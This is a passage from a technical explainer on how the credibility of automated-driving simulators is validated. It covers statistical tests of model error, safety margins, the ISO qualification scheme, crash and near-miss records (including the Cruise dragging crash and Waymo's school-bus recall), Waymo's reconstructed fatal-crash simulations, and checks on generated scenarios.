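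Correlation is one of these. On the wet road, at closing speeds of 4, 6, 8 and 10 metres per second, the formula gives 4, 7.5, 12 and 17.5 metres. A simulator with dry-road tyres gives 3, 5.25, 8 and 11.25. The correlation between the two sets is 0.9998 because they rise together almost perfectly. Yet the simulator is wrong by more than 6 metres at the highest speed. The root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference, reveals this error. Here it is 3.9 metres.

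Another measure on the list, the t-test, starts by assuming that the model is accurate and rejects it only if the data contradict this strongly enough. For the ten stops,

*t* = 0.3 × √10 / 0.37 ≈ 2.56,

which is above the usual limit of 2.26 for ten measurements, so the test rejects the model. If the engineers had made only three stops with the same average and spread, *t* would have been about 1.4, well below the limit of 4.3 for three measurements. A manufacturer could therefore pass more easily by testing less.

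A better method is to check whether the data show that the error is within the tolerance, as Zhao and colleagues did with near-miss rates. With ten stops, the 95% confidence interval for the average error runs from 0.03 to 0.57 metres, just inside the limit of 0.6. With three stops, it runs from −0.62 to 1.22 metres, so the manufacturer would have to keep testing. The two methods lead to opposite conclusions from the same measurements, and the Commission lets the manufacturer choose between them.

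All ten stops were at 8 metres per second, but the manufacturer wants to use the model at up to 12. Ciuffo and colleagues want the manufacturer to state how far the intended use extends beyond the validated conditions. The sensible response here would be to make some of the stops at 12 metres per second.

### From uncertainty to a safety margin

The last technical step is to estimate how far the simulated result could be from the real one. The European Commission asks the manufacturer to separate variation that it can only estimate, such as small differences between stops, from uncertainty that it could reduce by learning more. The manufacturer must then work out how both affect the result and add suitable safety margins. In the example, the engineers know the grip on one wet track but not on every wet motorway in the ODD, and they think it could be 10% lower elsewhere.

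| Source of uncertainty at 8 m/s | Allowance |
|---|---|
| Average error of the model, at the top of its 95% interval | 0.57 m |
| Variation between stops, at twice the standard deviation | 0.74 m |
| Roads with 10% less grip than the track | 0.89 m |
| Total | 2.20 m |

A simulated cut-in on a wet road now counts as a pass only if the car finishes at least 2.2 metres from the van. If the van cuts in 13 metres ahead, the simulated car finishes 1 metre from it, which would previously have passed but now fails. If the van cuts in 15 metres ahead, the car finishes 3 metres from it and still passes.

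The figure of 2.2 metres comes from adding the allowances, which assumes that everything goes wrong at once. If the manufacturer treated the last two allowances as independent and combined them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, it could argue for about 1.7 metres. The Commission prescribes neither a method nor a size. The margin also has to grow with speed, since a 10% loss of grip adds 2 metres at a closing speed of 12 metres per second, compared with 0.89 metres at 8 metres per second.

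All this evidence goes into a document called the simulation handbook, which the manufacturer delivers with the corresponding release of the toolchain and maintains for as long as it uses the tools. The manufacturer may reuse results from earlier credibility assessments, which saves work but makes the release records more important, because somebody has to check that the old results still apply.

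Ciuffo and colleagues suggest two scoring schemes for judging the whole file. NASA developed one after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The other, the Predictive Capability Maturity Model, gives a score from 0 to 3 in each of six categories and reports the lowest, average and highest. The lowest is worth checking first, because a toolchain with top marks in five categories and no validation at all would still average 2.5.

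### Qualifying the whole test environment

On 7 October, the standards body ISO (2026) published ISO/PAS 34506, a scheme for qualifying the virtual test environments in which developers evaluate automated driving systems. It is a "publicly available specification", although press coverage calls it a full international standard. The scheme covers open-loop and closed-loop tests. It does not cover the validation of individual models, such as those of sensors or vehicle dynamics, and does not assess how well the driving system performs.

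According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the ISO scheme qualifies a simulation environment on its performance, how its makers developed it, and how it is used. The Commission's assessment touches on all three, but the ISO scheme passes or fails the environment as a whole. In the braking example, performance would include whether the simulated car ends up where the real one did, and development would cover things like the release records. Usage needs separate attention because even an accurate simulator gives bad evidence if an engineer runs it outside its limits.

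The scheme is meant to give manufacturers, testing bodies and authorities a common method. It can support an application under UN Regulation 185 but doesn't replace that regulation's requirements. The policy lead of Wayve, a British developer that contributed to the scheme, told Highways News that the company hoped to see it extended to the latest simulation methods, which suggests it doesn't fully cover them yet.

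According to GlobalAutoRegs, an amendment to the draft UN Global Technical Regulation, proposed two weeks before the June 2026 vote, adds a paragraph requiring manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. The negotiators wanted Regulation 185 to have the same technical content, but the website's summary of the late changes to that regulation doesn't mention toolchains. Its earlier draft may already have contained the requirement.

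A written scope helps the assessor as well as the manufacturer. An assessor who doubts that the evidence is representative may ask for variations on the tested scenarios, but under the draft UN guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, these should be compatible with what the toolchain can do. If the handbook limits the braking model to closing speeds of up to 12 metres per second, the assessor knows that testing at 15 requires a different tool or a track test. Without a stated limit, the manufacturer could run the same model at 15 and submit the result.

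### When the simulated car sees everything

Euro NCAP, the programme that publishes safety ratings of new cars for European buyers, also uses virtual testing. Its protocol qualifies the simulation models against measurements from physical tests, but it allows idealised perception, which means the simulated car can be given the positions of other road users instead of having to detect them. Such a test can show whether the car brakes early and hard enough once it has the position of a van, but not whether its camera would have detected the van in low sun or how long that would have taken.

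Ciuffo and colleagues class sensor models of this kind as low fidelity, because they read the list of objects straight from the virtual scene. Medium-fidelity models add missed and false detections and the effects of weather. High-fidelity models imitate the sensor's physical process, for example by tracing the path of each laser pulse. The guidance calls for the highest fidelity in approval tests where perception is critical.

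Engineers can validate a sensor model in two ways. They can compare its raw output with that of the real sensor, for instance by dividing the road into cells and counting those that one lidar marks as occupied and the other as empty. They can also run the perception software on both outputs and compare the objects it detects. The second method shows whether a small sensor error affects the driving system. However, Safaei and colleagues found with camera images that software can give the same answer for different reasons.

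### Who sets the threshold, and who checks it

In the braking example, the manufacturer chose the 0.6-metre tolerance, ran the tests, selected the statistics and calculated the margin. There is a good case for letting a company set its own pass mark, though it may seem odd.

According to Ciuffo and colleagues, simulation tools vary so much that it is "practically impossible" to give meaningful metrics and thresholds for every combination. An error of 0.6 metres is tolerable for a motorway cut-in with a large margin, but it would make a test worthless in a parking garage, where the car may pass a pillar with 20 centimetres to spare. The right tolerance also depends on the driving software, since the same small delay can cause a crash if the software brakes late and be harmless if it brakes earlier. The manufacturer knows these details long before any regulator does. A single legal threshold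 would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others, and developers might tune their simulators to meet it in ways that worsen things the regulator didn't measure.

This is a convincing argument against common thresholds, but not against outside control over the thresholds manufacturers choose. A manufacturer that measures an error of 0.9 metres could then set its tolerance at 1 metre. The European Commission places the choice of threshold in the analysis stage, before validation, but Part 4 does not require the manufacturer to submit the figure to the authority before testing. Ciuffo and colleagues come closer to this by expecting the manufacturer to justify its target level of credibility and agree it with the authority, but their guidance is voluntary.

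The process for checking a simulator is weaker than the standards it is checked against. Under the heading "Independent validation results", the Commission requires the authority to assess the manufacturer's documents and says it "may carry out physical tests" of the complete toolchain, so an authority can accept a simulator without taking any measurements of its own. Barbedienne and colleagues define credibility as confidence based on independent evidence, but find that the existing frameworks from NASA and industry rely largely on what the model's makers report about themselves. They consider the EU rules a useful baseline, though general and qualitative.

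An authority could improve on this with little extra effort by asking the manufacturer to submit simulated predictions before the physical tests that approval already requires. Each cut-in on the track would then also test the simulator, and the manufacturer couldn't adjust the tolerance afterwards.

### Credible parts in a misleading whole

Errors that are harmless separately can combine to cause a collision, as the slope, the worn tyres and the slower processor did in the dry-road cut-in. A toolchain may therefore be misleading even if an assessor has accepted each model in it. Barbedienne and colleagues reviewed five credibility frameworks, including the EU's, and concluded that all were designed for single models and that none has a systematic way to judge models in combination.

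This is somewhat too harsh as a description of the EU rules. The European Commission requires the manufacturer to carry uncertainties through the whole toolchain, and it lists validation of the integrated system as one option. But validation "may consist of one or more" of four approaches, and the first is to validate the subsystem models. A manufacturer could therefore argue that it had met the requirement without comparing a complete simulated cut-in with a real one.

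Ciuffo and colleagues think engineers must validate both the whole simulation toolchain and its parts to make it as credible as possible. Testing the whole toolchain catches errors that arise between the parts. Testing the parts gives engineers some reason to trust the toolchain in conditions where they have no complete test to compare it with. The guidance suggests validating the whole toolchain in stages. Engineers first replay a real drive in the simulator and compare the simulated sensor data with the recorded data. They then compare what the perception software detects in each. Finally, they let the driving system control the simulated car and compare the outcome with the real drive.

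Barbedienne and colleagues would instead start by asking how much each model affects the result on which the decision depends. Ordinary sensitivity analysis doesn't quite answer this, because it deals with single parameters, and a tyre model may have dozens. AI researchers sometimes remove part of a neural network to see what changes, but the simulation can't run without a tyre model, so the review suggests replacing a model with a cruder version. Swapping the wet-road tyres for dry ones changes *D* from 12 metres to 8, so the tyre model needs the best evidence available. If swapping the steering model changes *D* by 2 centimetres, a rough one is enough, at least for cut-ins in which the car only brakes.

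The proposal is so far only an idea. The review contains no experiment, and its ratings of the methods are the reviewers' own judgements. It also points out that most validation needs real reference data. For a complete simulation these data are often missing, either because the car doesn't exist yet or because suppliers can't share their test results, and no method of analysis removes this obstacle. For a violent cut-in on a wet motorway, the reference would have to be a track test of the whole car or a detailed record of a real event.

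## Records of hazardous situations and what rerunning them shows

Engineers can rarely stage a violent cut-in in heavy rain, so they look for records of real ones. A hazard record describes a crash, near miss or other dangerous situation in enough detail to rebuild it or compare it with a simulated one. Police forces, crash investigators, insurers, researchers and robotaxi companies keep such records, mostly for purposes unrelated to simulation.

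### Six kinds of record

If the van from the earlier examples cut in 10 metres ahead of an ordinary car, each kind of record would preserve a different part of the event.

| Kind of record | What it might contain about the cut-in | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Police crash report | Place, weather, a sketch, witness statements, injuries | Near misses, many minor crashes, measured speeds |
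| In-depth crash investigation | Measurements of the scene and the vehicles, and an estimate of how they moved before impact | Near misses and most ordinary crashes |
| Naturalistic driving study | Video and motion data from a volunteer's car, even if nobody crashed | Enough severe crashes to study |
| Insurance claim | Damage, injuries and cost | How the vehicles moved |
| Scenario database | Speeds, gap and paths in a form that a simulator can run | How often the situation occurs |
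| Report by an ADS operator | A written account of the crash, if one of the vehicles was driving itself | Near misses and the miles driven |

Police reports are by far the most numerous crash records, covering almost 6 million crashes in the United States in 2022. In-depth programmes, such as the German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS), send specialists to examine a much smaller number. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) note in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* that large, nationally representative collections of reconstructed fatal crashes generally do not exist. Naturalistic studies of volunteers' everyday driving don't fill that gap, because the volunteers would have to drive an enormous distance before many fatal crashes occurred.

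Scenario databases draw on the other records. Waymo's held thousands of situations in 2021, taken from naturalistic driving, crash databases and the company's road tests. Some databases are shared so that several developers and authorities can run the same tests, which makes results easier to compare. However, a situation missing from all the original records will also be missing from the database.

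### Crashes and miles that nobody counted

Many crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo, citing an NHTSA study, says about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. For crashes that damage only property, it gives 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, citing the same study for both, so any correction for minor crashes is rough.

Correcting for unreported crashes has a large effect on comparisons with human drivers. If police hear of only 68 in every 100 injury crashes, an analyst divides the police count by 0.68 to estimate the true number. Waymo includes this correction in its human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for its own cars. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would be about 74% lower than the benchmark instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct its benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments, so those comparisons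 may understate its advantage.

Reports by ADS operators have the opposite bias, because they include very minor contacts. IIHS researchers judged that only 22% of 736 public-road crashes with the automation engaged were serious enough for a police report. In 41% of the crashes that Waymo reported, excluding those involving pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Comparing Waymo's rate of all reported crashes per mile with police statistics would make its cars look far worse than they are.

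Comparing rates in different units can also mislead. In 2022, crashes in the United States involved 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles but only 1.9 crashes, because many crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts its own vehicles that crash, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. An analyst who used 1.9 would conclude that a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers was nearly 80% worse.

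To calculate a rate, analysts also need to know how much people drove in the relevant conditions. Waymo can adjust its benchmark for the parts of a city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. A crash rate for sober drivers is also hard to calculate, since nobody knows how many miles drunk drivers cover. The data are poorer still for single scenarios. A database might contain 40 cut-ins at 10 metres but not record whether drivers meet one every thousand miles or every million, which limits its use for judging generated scenarios.

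### What operators have to report

In June 2021, NHTSA issued a Standing General Order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance. NHTSA's *Consent Order* with the robotaxi company Cruise, signed in September 2024, sets out the deadlines that applied at the time. A company had to report a crash within one calendar day of learning of it and send an update on the tenth day. It had to report any important information it learned later by the fifteenth of the following month. It also had to give a written account of what happened before, during and after the crash.

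NHTSA has amended the order since then. For a few months in 2025, the form had no zip code field, which made it harder for researchers who relied on the official reports to link crashes to neighbourhoods.

The order covers crashes, so regulators have to learn of most near misses in other ways. When NHTSA investigated how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, it had two crash reports from the company and also found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

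The European Commission distinguishes in-service monitoring from in-service reporting. Monitoring means collecting data from the manufacturer and other sources to find out how safely the system performs on the road. Reporting covers the data the manufacturer reports as evidence of that performance, and the 2022 regulation specifies which data must go to the approval authorities. Neither definition is limited to crashes, so a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone can be relevant evidence, and the "other sources" could include a camera on the bus.

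### The Cruise crash

Records of human driving are a poor guide to dangers that automated systems themselves create. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard and moved right but still hit her. The engineering firm Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

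After a collision, Cruise's software was supposed to choose between staying put and pulling over out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software misclassified the impact as a side collision and ordered the car to pull over. The car had already stopped, but it set off again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres).

Human drivers sometimes drag people too, but for different reasons. In this case, a program misjudged which part of the car was hit. Crash databases are also mainly useful for studying the seconds before an impact, and the dangerous decision in this case came after it.

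Cruise reviewed its driving history, ran extensive simulations, and estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles, or 1 to 10 times per 100 million miles. For comparison, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers on its city streets is about 21 vehicles in crashes with serious injury or death over the same distance. A single fault in one subsystem could therefore have been a substantial part of the total risk. Yet a fleet that drove 5 million miles would have had only a 5% to 39% chance of at least one such collision. Simulation helped Cruise study the fault once the company knew what to look for.

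The written record of the crash was incomplete for a month. Cruise gave NHTSA a video on 3 October, but didn't mention in its reports of that day and 11 October that the car had moved again and dragged the pedestrian. Cruise first described this in an update on 3 November. A simulation based only on the first two reports would have ended before the car moved again.

Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. It also had to send NHTSA regular reports of its mileage in each zip code and its cars' known traffic violations, including those that had not led to a citation. Researchers would need the same information from every operator to calculate rates for events other than crashes.

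### Waymo and the school buses

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, but the hazard behind Waymo's December 2025 recall had a new cause. Waymo's cars are designed to stop for school buses with flashing red lights, and also to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), these features began to conflict with each other after the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars stopped or slowed for a school bus, calculated that they might be in its way, and drove on while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

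Waymo had deployed the release widely by mid-September, and its field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions, so a crash database would not show the problem. The evidence came from Waymo's monitoring, citations, and schools. In Austin, Texas, the school district documented 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

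The incidents continued after the update, and at least one had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of it by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children. It queried a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who could advise the car, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

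The car had stopped correctly before the remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. A simulation that left out the assistant, or assumed that assistants are always right, could not have reproduced this failure.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the fault. Claims Journal reported that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. NHTSA has not yet established whether the update was inadequate or the later incidents had other causes, such as mistakes by assistants. Waymo reported that it had successfully validated the update before deployment, so the inquiry will also test its validation methods.

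### How engineers rebuild a crash

With a detailed enough record of a real crash, a developer can investigate whether its system would have avoided it. In a counterfactual simulation, engineers reconstruct the road and the vehicles' movements, then replace one of the drivers with the ADS. The test is still simulated, and Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that real-world content alone doesn't establish that a system would behave the same way on the road.

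Waymo published an influential example in 2021, based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo had an outside engineering firm reconstruct the crashes. The firm didn't know who would run the simulations or why, which reduced the risk that it would favour Waymo. It used police reports, photographs, scene diagrams and witness statements, and sometimes surveillance footage or data from a vehicle's event recorder. For each crash, it produced a single version of how everyone had moved. Waymo combined these reconstructions with a 3D map recorded by its own cars.

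Replacing the human driver with an automated driving system in a rerun could give a misleading result. Suppose a driver approached a junction at 25 metres per second, where the limit was 20, and hit an oncoming car that turned left across the lane. Four seconds before the crash, the driver was 100 metres away. From the same point, a system driving at the limit would take five seconds to arrive, and the turning car might already be gone. The system would then appear to have avoided the crash, but only because it reached the junction a second later.

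Scanlon and colleagues therefore shifted the simulated car's starting position so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. In this example, the car would be 80 metres from the junction four seconds before the collision. They started the car well before that point, while the other vehicle was still out of its sensors' range, and then let the ADS drive normally. The simulation modelled the sensors' range, field of view and delays, but only their average performance.

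When information was missing, the researchers usually made the test harder. If they didn't know when a traffic light had changed to amber, they tried times half a second apart and used the one with the worst outcome. They ran each case five times and again used the worst result, although the repeats hardly differed.

### Seventy-two fatal crashes

Chandler had 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017, and the researchers had usable material for 91 of them. They could not replace a pedestrian, a motorcyclist or a lorry driver with the Waymo system. They also excluded roads with speed limits above 45 mph and places where their map didn't fit. This left 72 crashes, and in 19 of them they could replace either of two drivers, so there were 91 simulations.

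They called the road user who made the first unexpected move the initiator, and the one who had to react the responder.

| Driver replaced by the Waymo system | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Crash unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

The perfect score for initiators is not very surprising. The original drivers had made mistakes such as running red lights, drifting out of their lanes, and turning without a large enough gap. A system that obeys traffic lights and keeps to its lane won't start those crashes. The result is still valuable because such mistakes kill many people, but it doesn't show whether the system makes mistakes of its own.

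The results for responders are a better test of how the system handles danger. In this role, the system avoided all ten crashes with pedestrians and 17 of the 21 at intersections. In 20 of the 32 crashes it avoided, it didn't need to brake or steer sharply, often because it slowed down early. It made four other crashes less severe, and in all four someone turned left across its path at the last moment. In one of these, the car's impact speed fell only from 43 to 35 mph, while in another it fell from 39 to 13 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury dropped from 11% to 0.7%. The remaining three crashes were unchanged because another vehicle hit the car from behind.

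Waymo used its February 2021 software, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. The sample was also small. If the 39 responder cases were a random sample of similar crashes, the true share the system would avoid could plausibly be from about 67% to 91%.

A national database would supply more crashes, but they might not be relevant. For example, crashes between turning or crossing vehicles make up a larger share of fatal crashes in Chandler than in the rest of the Phoenix area. A developer may therefore have to choose between many crashes from elsewhere and a few from the place where its cars will drive, which Scanlon and colleagues call the "ODD dilemma". The Chandler crashes suit the streets that Waymo served at the time. However, the road was dry in every crash for which the police recorded its condition, so these crashes offer no evidence about a cut-in on a wet motorway.

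Each simulation also depended on one reconstruction, which could be wrong. In the dry-road cut-in at 10 metres, the car avoids the van if the van is travelling at 22 metres per second. Suppose investigators know only that the van's speed was between 19 and 25 metres per second. The car avoids a collision at about 71% of the speeds in that range, but a single run at 22 would count as a crash avoided. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that some of their avoided intersection crashes were close calls and suggest varying the uncertain quantities in future work.

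### Choosing a fair comparison

A collection of human crashes leaves out the hazardous situations that human drivers handled safely but an automated driving system (ADS) might not. Suppose people meet a million hazardous situations and crash in 100 of them. In the same situations, an ADS avoids 90 of those crashes but has 50 others where people didn't crash. It crashes 60 times in total, 40% fewer than people, but rerunning only the 100 human crashes would give a reduction of 90%.

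The original drivers are also an easy standard to beat, since some of them may have been drunk, tired or distracted. For a harder comparison, Waymo uses NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger. Waymo tested this model and its own system on the Chandler crashes, only in the responder role. It left out crashes where another vehicle hit the car from behind, because even an attentive driver could do little about those.

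The model takes over at the speed and position that the Waymo system had when the danger arose. This isolates the emergency response but also gives the imaginary human the benefit of the system's cautious driving up to that point. The comparison therefore can't measure the advantage of avoiding danger in the first place, which accounted for most of the crashes that Waymo's system avoided in 2021.

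Few of the Chandler crashes show how the system responds in an emergency. In the 2021 simulations, excluding crashes from behind, the system had to brake or steer sharply in only 16 responder cases. It avoided 12 of the crashes and made the other four less severe. In a set that small, a difference of one or two crashes between the system and the model would be weak evidence that either was better. Waymo's wider collision-avoidance programme uses thousands of situations, including some much less severe ones, and also compares the system with a simulated human driver.

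### The other driver's response

In the Chandler simulations, the other road user never reacted to the Waymo car, even if the real person had braked or swerved. Scanlon and colleagues consider this assumption generally conservative, because people often try to avoid a crash at the last moment. That seems right when a turning driver could brake and leave more room, but in other situations a reaction could make things worse.

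In two of the simulations, an oncoming vehicle moved into the Waymo car's lane. The car avoided a collision in one by braking so that the vehicle passed in front of it, and in the other by moving right within its lane so that the vehicle passed behind it. Both manoeuvres worked because the oncoming vehicle didn't change course. A real driver who suddenly noticed the danger might have swerved back into the Waymo car's path.

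A left turn can go wrong in a similar way. If a car 5 metres long crosses a lane 3.5 metres wide at 6 metres per second, it blocks the lane for about 1.4 seconds. An approaching ADS could slow down just enough to arrive after the car has gone. But if the turning driver sees the ADS, panics and stops in the lane, the ADS has to stop completely or steer around the car.

The police files also contained little information about other traffic. A simulated car can brake at full force without being hit from behind if the simulation has no car behind it. Vehicles missing from the files might also have hidden the danger from the car's sensors for longer.

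Adding simulated drivers who react would make these tests more realistic, but it would not reveal what would have happened in a particular crash. The researchers would have to assume how the other driver would have responded to a car that behaved differently from the one they met. The original situation might not even have arisen, because some drivers may have turned across the road after misjudging the speed of someone driving too fast, and they might have waited for a slower car. Others might misjudge what a driverless car is about to do and create a danger that does not appear in records of crashes involving only human drivers.

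### Comparison with Waymo's record on the road

On public roads, other people's responses are real. Waymo publishes these rates for its driverless cars on surface streets in five areas, with data through June 2026.

| Type of crash | Waymo vehicles per million miles | Human-driven vehicles per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
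| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Airbag deployment in the vehicle itself | 0.05 | 1.06 |

It is a coincidence that the 82% reduction in injury crashes on the road matches the share of responder crashes that the system avoided in the Chandler simulations. The Chandler figure covers only selected fatal crashes. The road figure compares the rates of all injury crashes, including any that the Waymo car started and any in situations that a human driver would have handled safely.

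A breakdown by crash type is more useful for comparison. Waymo uses the crash types from an earlier paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, in which Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues studied 56.7 million driverless miles. Its cars have had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. For front-to-rear crashes, the figures are 88 and 169, a much smaller reduction. In the Chandler simulations, the system similarly avoided most intersection crashes but none in which another vehicle hit it from behind. This agreement is encouraging but too general to validate any particular simulation.

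Independent researchers at IIHS also found a large reduction when they compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places and period. Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough for a police report was 68% lower. Empty cars are unlikely to explain most of the improvement. Waymo points out that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbags deployed were down by 82%, the same as injury crashes.

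Waymo's mileage is still too small to compare fatal crashes alone, so its road record can't confirm the Chandler results, which were about fatal crashes. The published rates also combine all versions of the software. The school-bus fault doesn't appear in those rates because the cars that drove past the buses didn't hit anyone.

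## How generated data is checked against the records

Developers can also use records of crashes and near misses to check the hazardous situations their software generates. A company with 40 recorded short-range cut-ins might generate 40,000 more. An approval authority then needs to know whether the generated cut-ins could happen on a real road, and whether the software has left out any that do happen.

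### Why looking realistic is not enough

A generated video might show the van cutting in at night, with convincing spray and reflections, and moving a full lane width of 3.5 metres in half a second. A viewer may see nothing wrong. But if the van speeds up sideways for the first half of the move and slows down for the second, it has to accelerate at 56 m/s², and even a dry road allows only about 8 m/s². A car that hits this van has failed to avoid a move that no real driver could make.

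Appearance can also mislead a developer who is choosing between generators. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) compares two driving world models, Vista and Epona. A world model is a program that has learned from recordings to predict what happens next, in this case the next few seconds of video from a car's camera. The researchers commanded a manoeuvre, such as curving left or stopping, in each of 400 clips. They then used another program to work out from the generated video what the car had done.

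| | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Commanded manoeuvre carried out | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |

Vista's videos were slightly closer to real ones in appearance, as measured by Fréchet video distance, but Epona followed commands much better. Fréchet video distance compares the overall statistics of generated and real clips, so it doesn't detect when a car goes straight on instead of turning as it should. One pair of models isn't enough to establish how often the two rankings conflict, but it is enough to rule out choosing a simulator by appearance. Both models were poor at starting and stopping, and a car's most important response when a van cuts in is to stop.

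A fuller examination could proceed in roughly this order:

| Check | Question about the generated cut-ins |
|---|---|
| Origin | Which recordings, models and settings produced them? |
| Physical plausibility | Could a real van move like this? |
| Distributions | Do speeds, gaps, near misses and crashes occur in realistic proportions? |
| Coverage | Can the program produce every kind of cut-in on record? |
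| Response | Does the car react to a copy of a recorded cut-in as it did to the original? |
| Expert review | Are the cut-ins that match no record believable? |

Software can trace the origin of every scenario and test its physics. Comparing responses and consulting experts take much more work, so a developer would do these for fewer scenarios.

### Where the data came from

Each generated scenario needs a note listing the recording or crash report it started from, the version of the generator, the instructions, and the random seed, which is a number that lets an engineer produce the same scenario again. Without this note, nobody can tell which details came from measurements. If a van cuts in front of a car in the scenario, the gap between them might come from a lidar, the van's speed from a witness's guess, and the rain from a typed instruction.

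Tracing the data's origin can also reveal what was excluded from the start. When the chipmaker NVIDIA prepared the training videos for its OmniDreams world model, it discarded sequences in which the car's recorded path jumped or the labelling software was very unsure about the objects around the car (*NVIDIA OmniDreams*, 2026). These filters were meant to remove faulty data, but a violent impact or a very unusual object might also trigger them.

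The request sent to a generator doesn't prove what it produced. In *WM-Cov*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night that produces a daytime scene with only vehicles. Of the 360 requests they sent to a test system built around a world model, 304 (84%) were fully realised and 56 partially. They therefore count separately what the tester requested, what happened in the simulation, and what remains after removing implausible scenes, generator errors and duplicates. Duplicates can greatly inflate the number of failures. If 50 of 60 generated collisions are near copies of the same cut-in, the developer has found about 11 distinct failures.

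### Holding records back

A generator tends to match the records used to build it, just as a braking model matches the stops used to calibrate it, so it must be validated against different records. The survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues likewise classifies the real data that went into a method separately from the evidence for the method's claims.

Generators often use crash records. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes systems that turn written accident descriptions or sketches into simulated scenarios, and notes that such data are cheap. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds crashes from NHTSA reports on road layouts taken from public maps. This is a good use of the records, but a record used in a generator can no longer be used to test it.

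Developers therefore need to hold some records back, and a random selection is usually not good enough. The same crash may appear in a police report, an insurance claim and an operator's report, and a single near miss may fill several video clips. If one copy goes into the generator and another into the test, the test isn't independent. It is safer to hold back whole groups:

- **By time.** The developer builds the generator from records up to the end of 2024 and tests it on those from 2025 and 2026. This shows whether it can cope with new kinds of vehicle and with hazards that newer driving software creates.
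- **By place.** The developer leaves out a whole city, which shows whether the generator has learned about traffic in general or only about particular junctions.
- **By source.** The developer builds from police reports and tests on near misses from a fleet, after removing any events that appear in both. This shows whether the generator has inherited the gaps in police data.

Holding records back by date has become more important now that some developers start from general video models. The maker of such a model may have trained it on an enormous collection of videos. An outside assessor can't tell whether that collection included dashcam footage of a particular crash, unless the crash happened after the training ended, in which case the footage can't have been included.

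Holding back records is difficult because hazard records are scarce. If a developer holds back 8 of its 40 cut-ins and the generator can reproduce all 8, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the generator covers at least 69% of such cut-ins, because 0.69⁸ is about 0.05. The developer could test on all 40 by building the generator five times, leaving out a different eight each time, but this evaluates the method of building generators more than any one finished generator. Held-back records also become a weaker test if engineers see the score, adjust the generator and test it again on the same eight, because the generator has then been partly fitted to those records.

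### Physical plausibility

Some physical limits don't depend on any database. With a grip limit of 8 m/s², the van needs at least 1.3 seconds to move 3.5 metres sideways. If rain halves the grip, the van needs about 1.9 seconds. A generated lane change that takes 1.5 seconds is therefore possible on a dry road but not on a wet one, so the developer has to check the movement and the weather together.

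Generated sensor data need separate checks. The van should keep its size and shape from one image to the next and hide whatever is behind it, and the camera and lidar should place it at the same distance.

A plausibility filter can also be too strict. A filter that rejected any simulated pedestrian moving faster than a person can run might have deleted a simulation of the Cruise crash as an error, because the first impact threw the pedestrian into the next lane. Developers can guard against this by first running the filter on reconstructions of real crashes. If it rejects one, either the filter or the reconstruction is wrong.

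### Comparing whole sets of scenarios

A set of cut-ins may be unrealistic even if each one is physically possible, for example if every driver leaves the smallest gap that physics allows. To detect this, the developer has to compare the whole set with the records.

NeuralNDE, a 2023 system for generating everyday traffic, provides an early example of checking generated data against records. According to Xia and colleagues, its developers aimed for "statistical realism", which meant matching recorded traffic. They compared crash rates, crash types and severity, near misses, vehicle speeds, following distances, and how drivers gave way.

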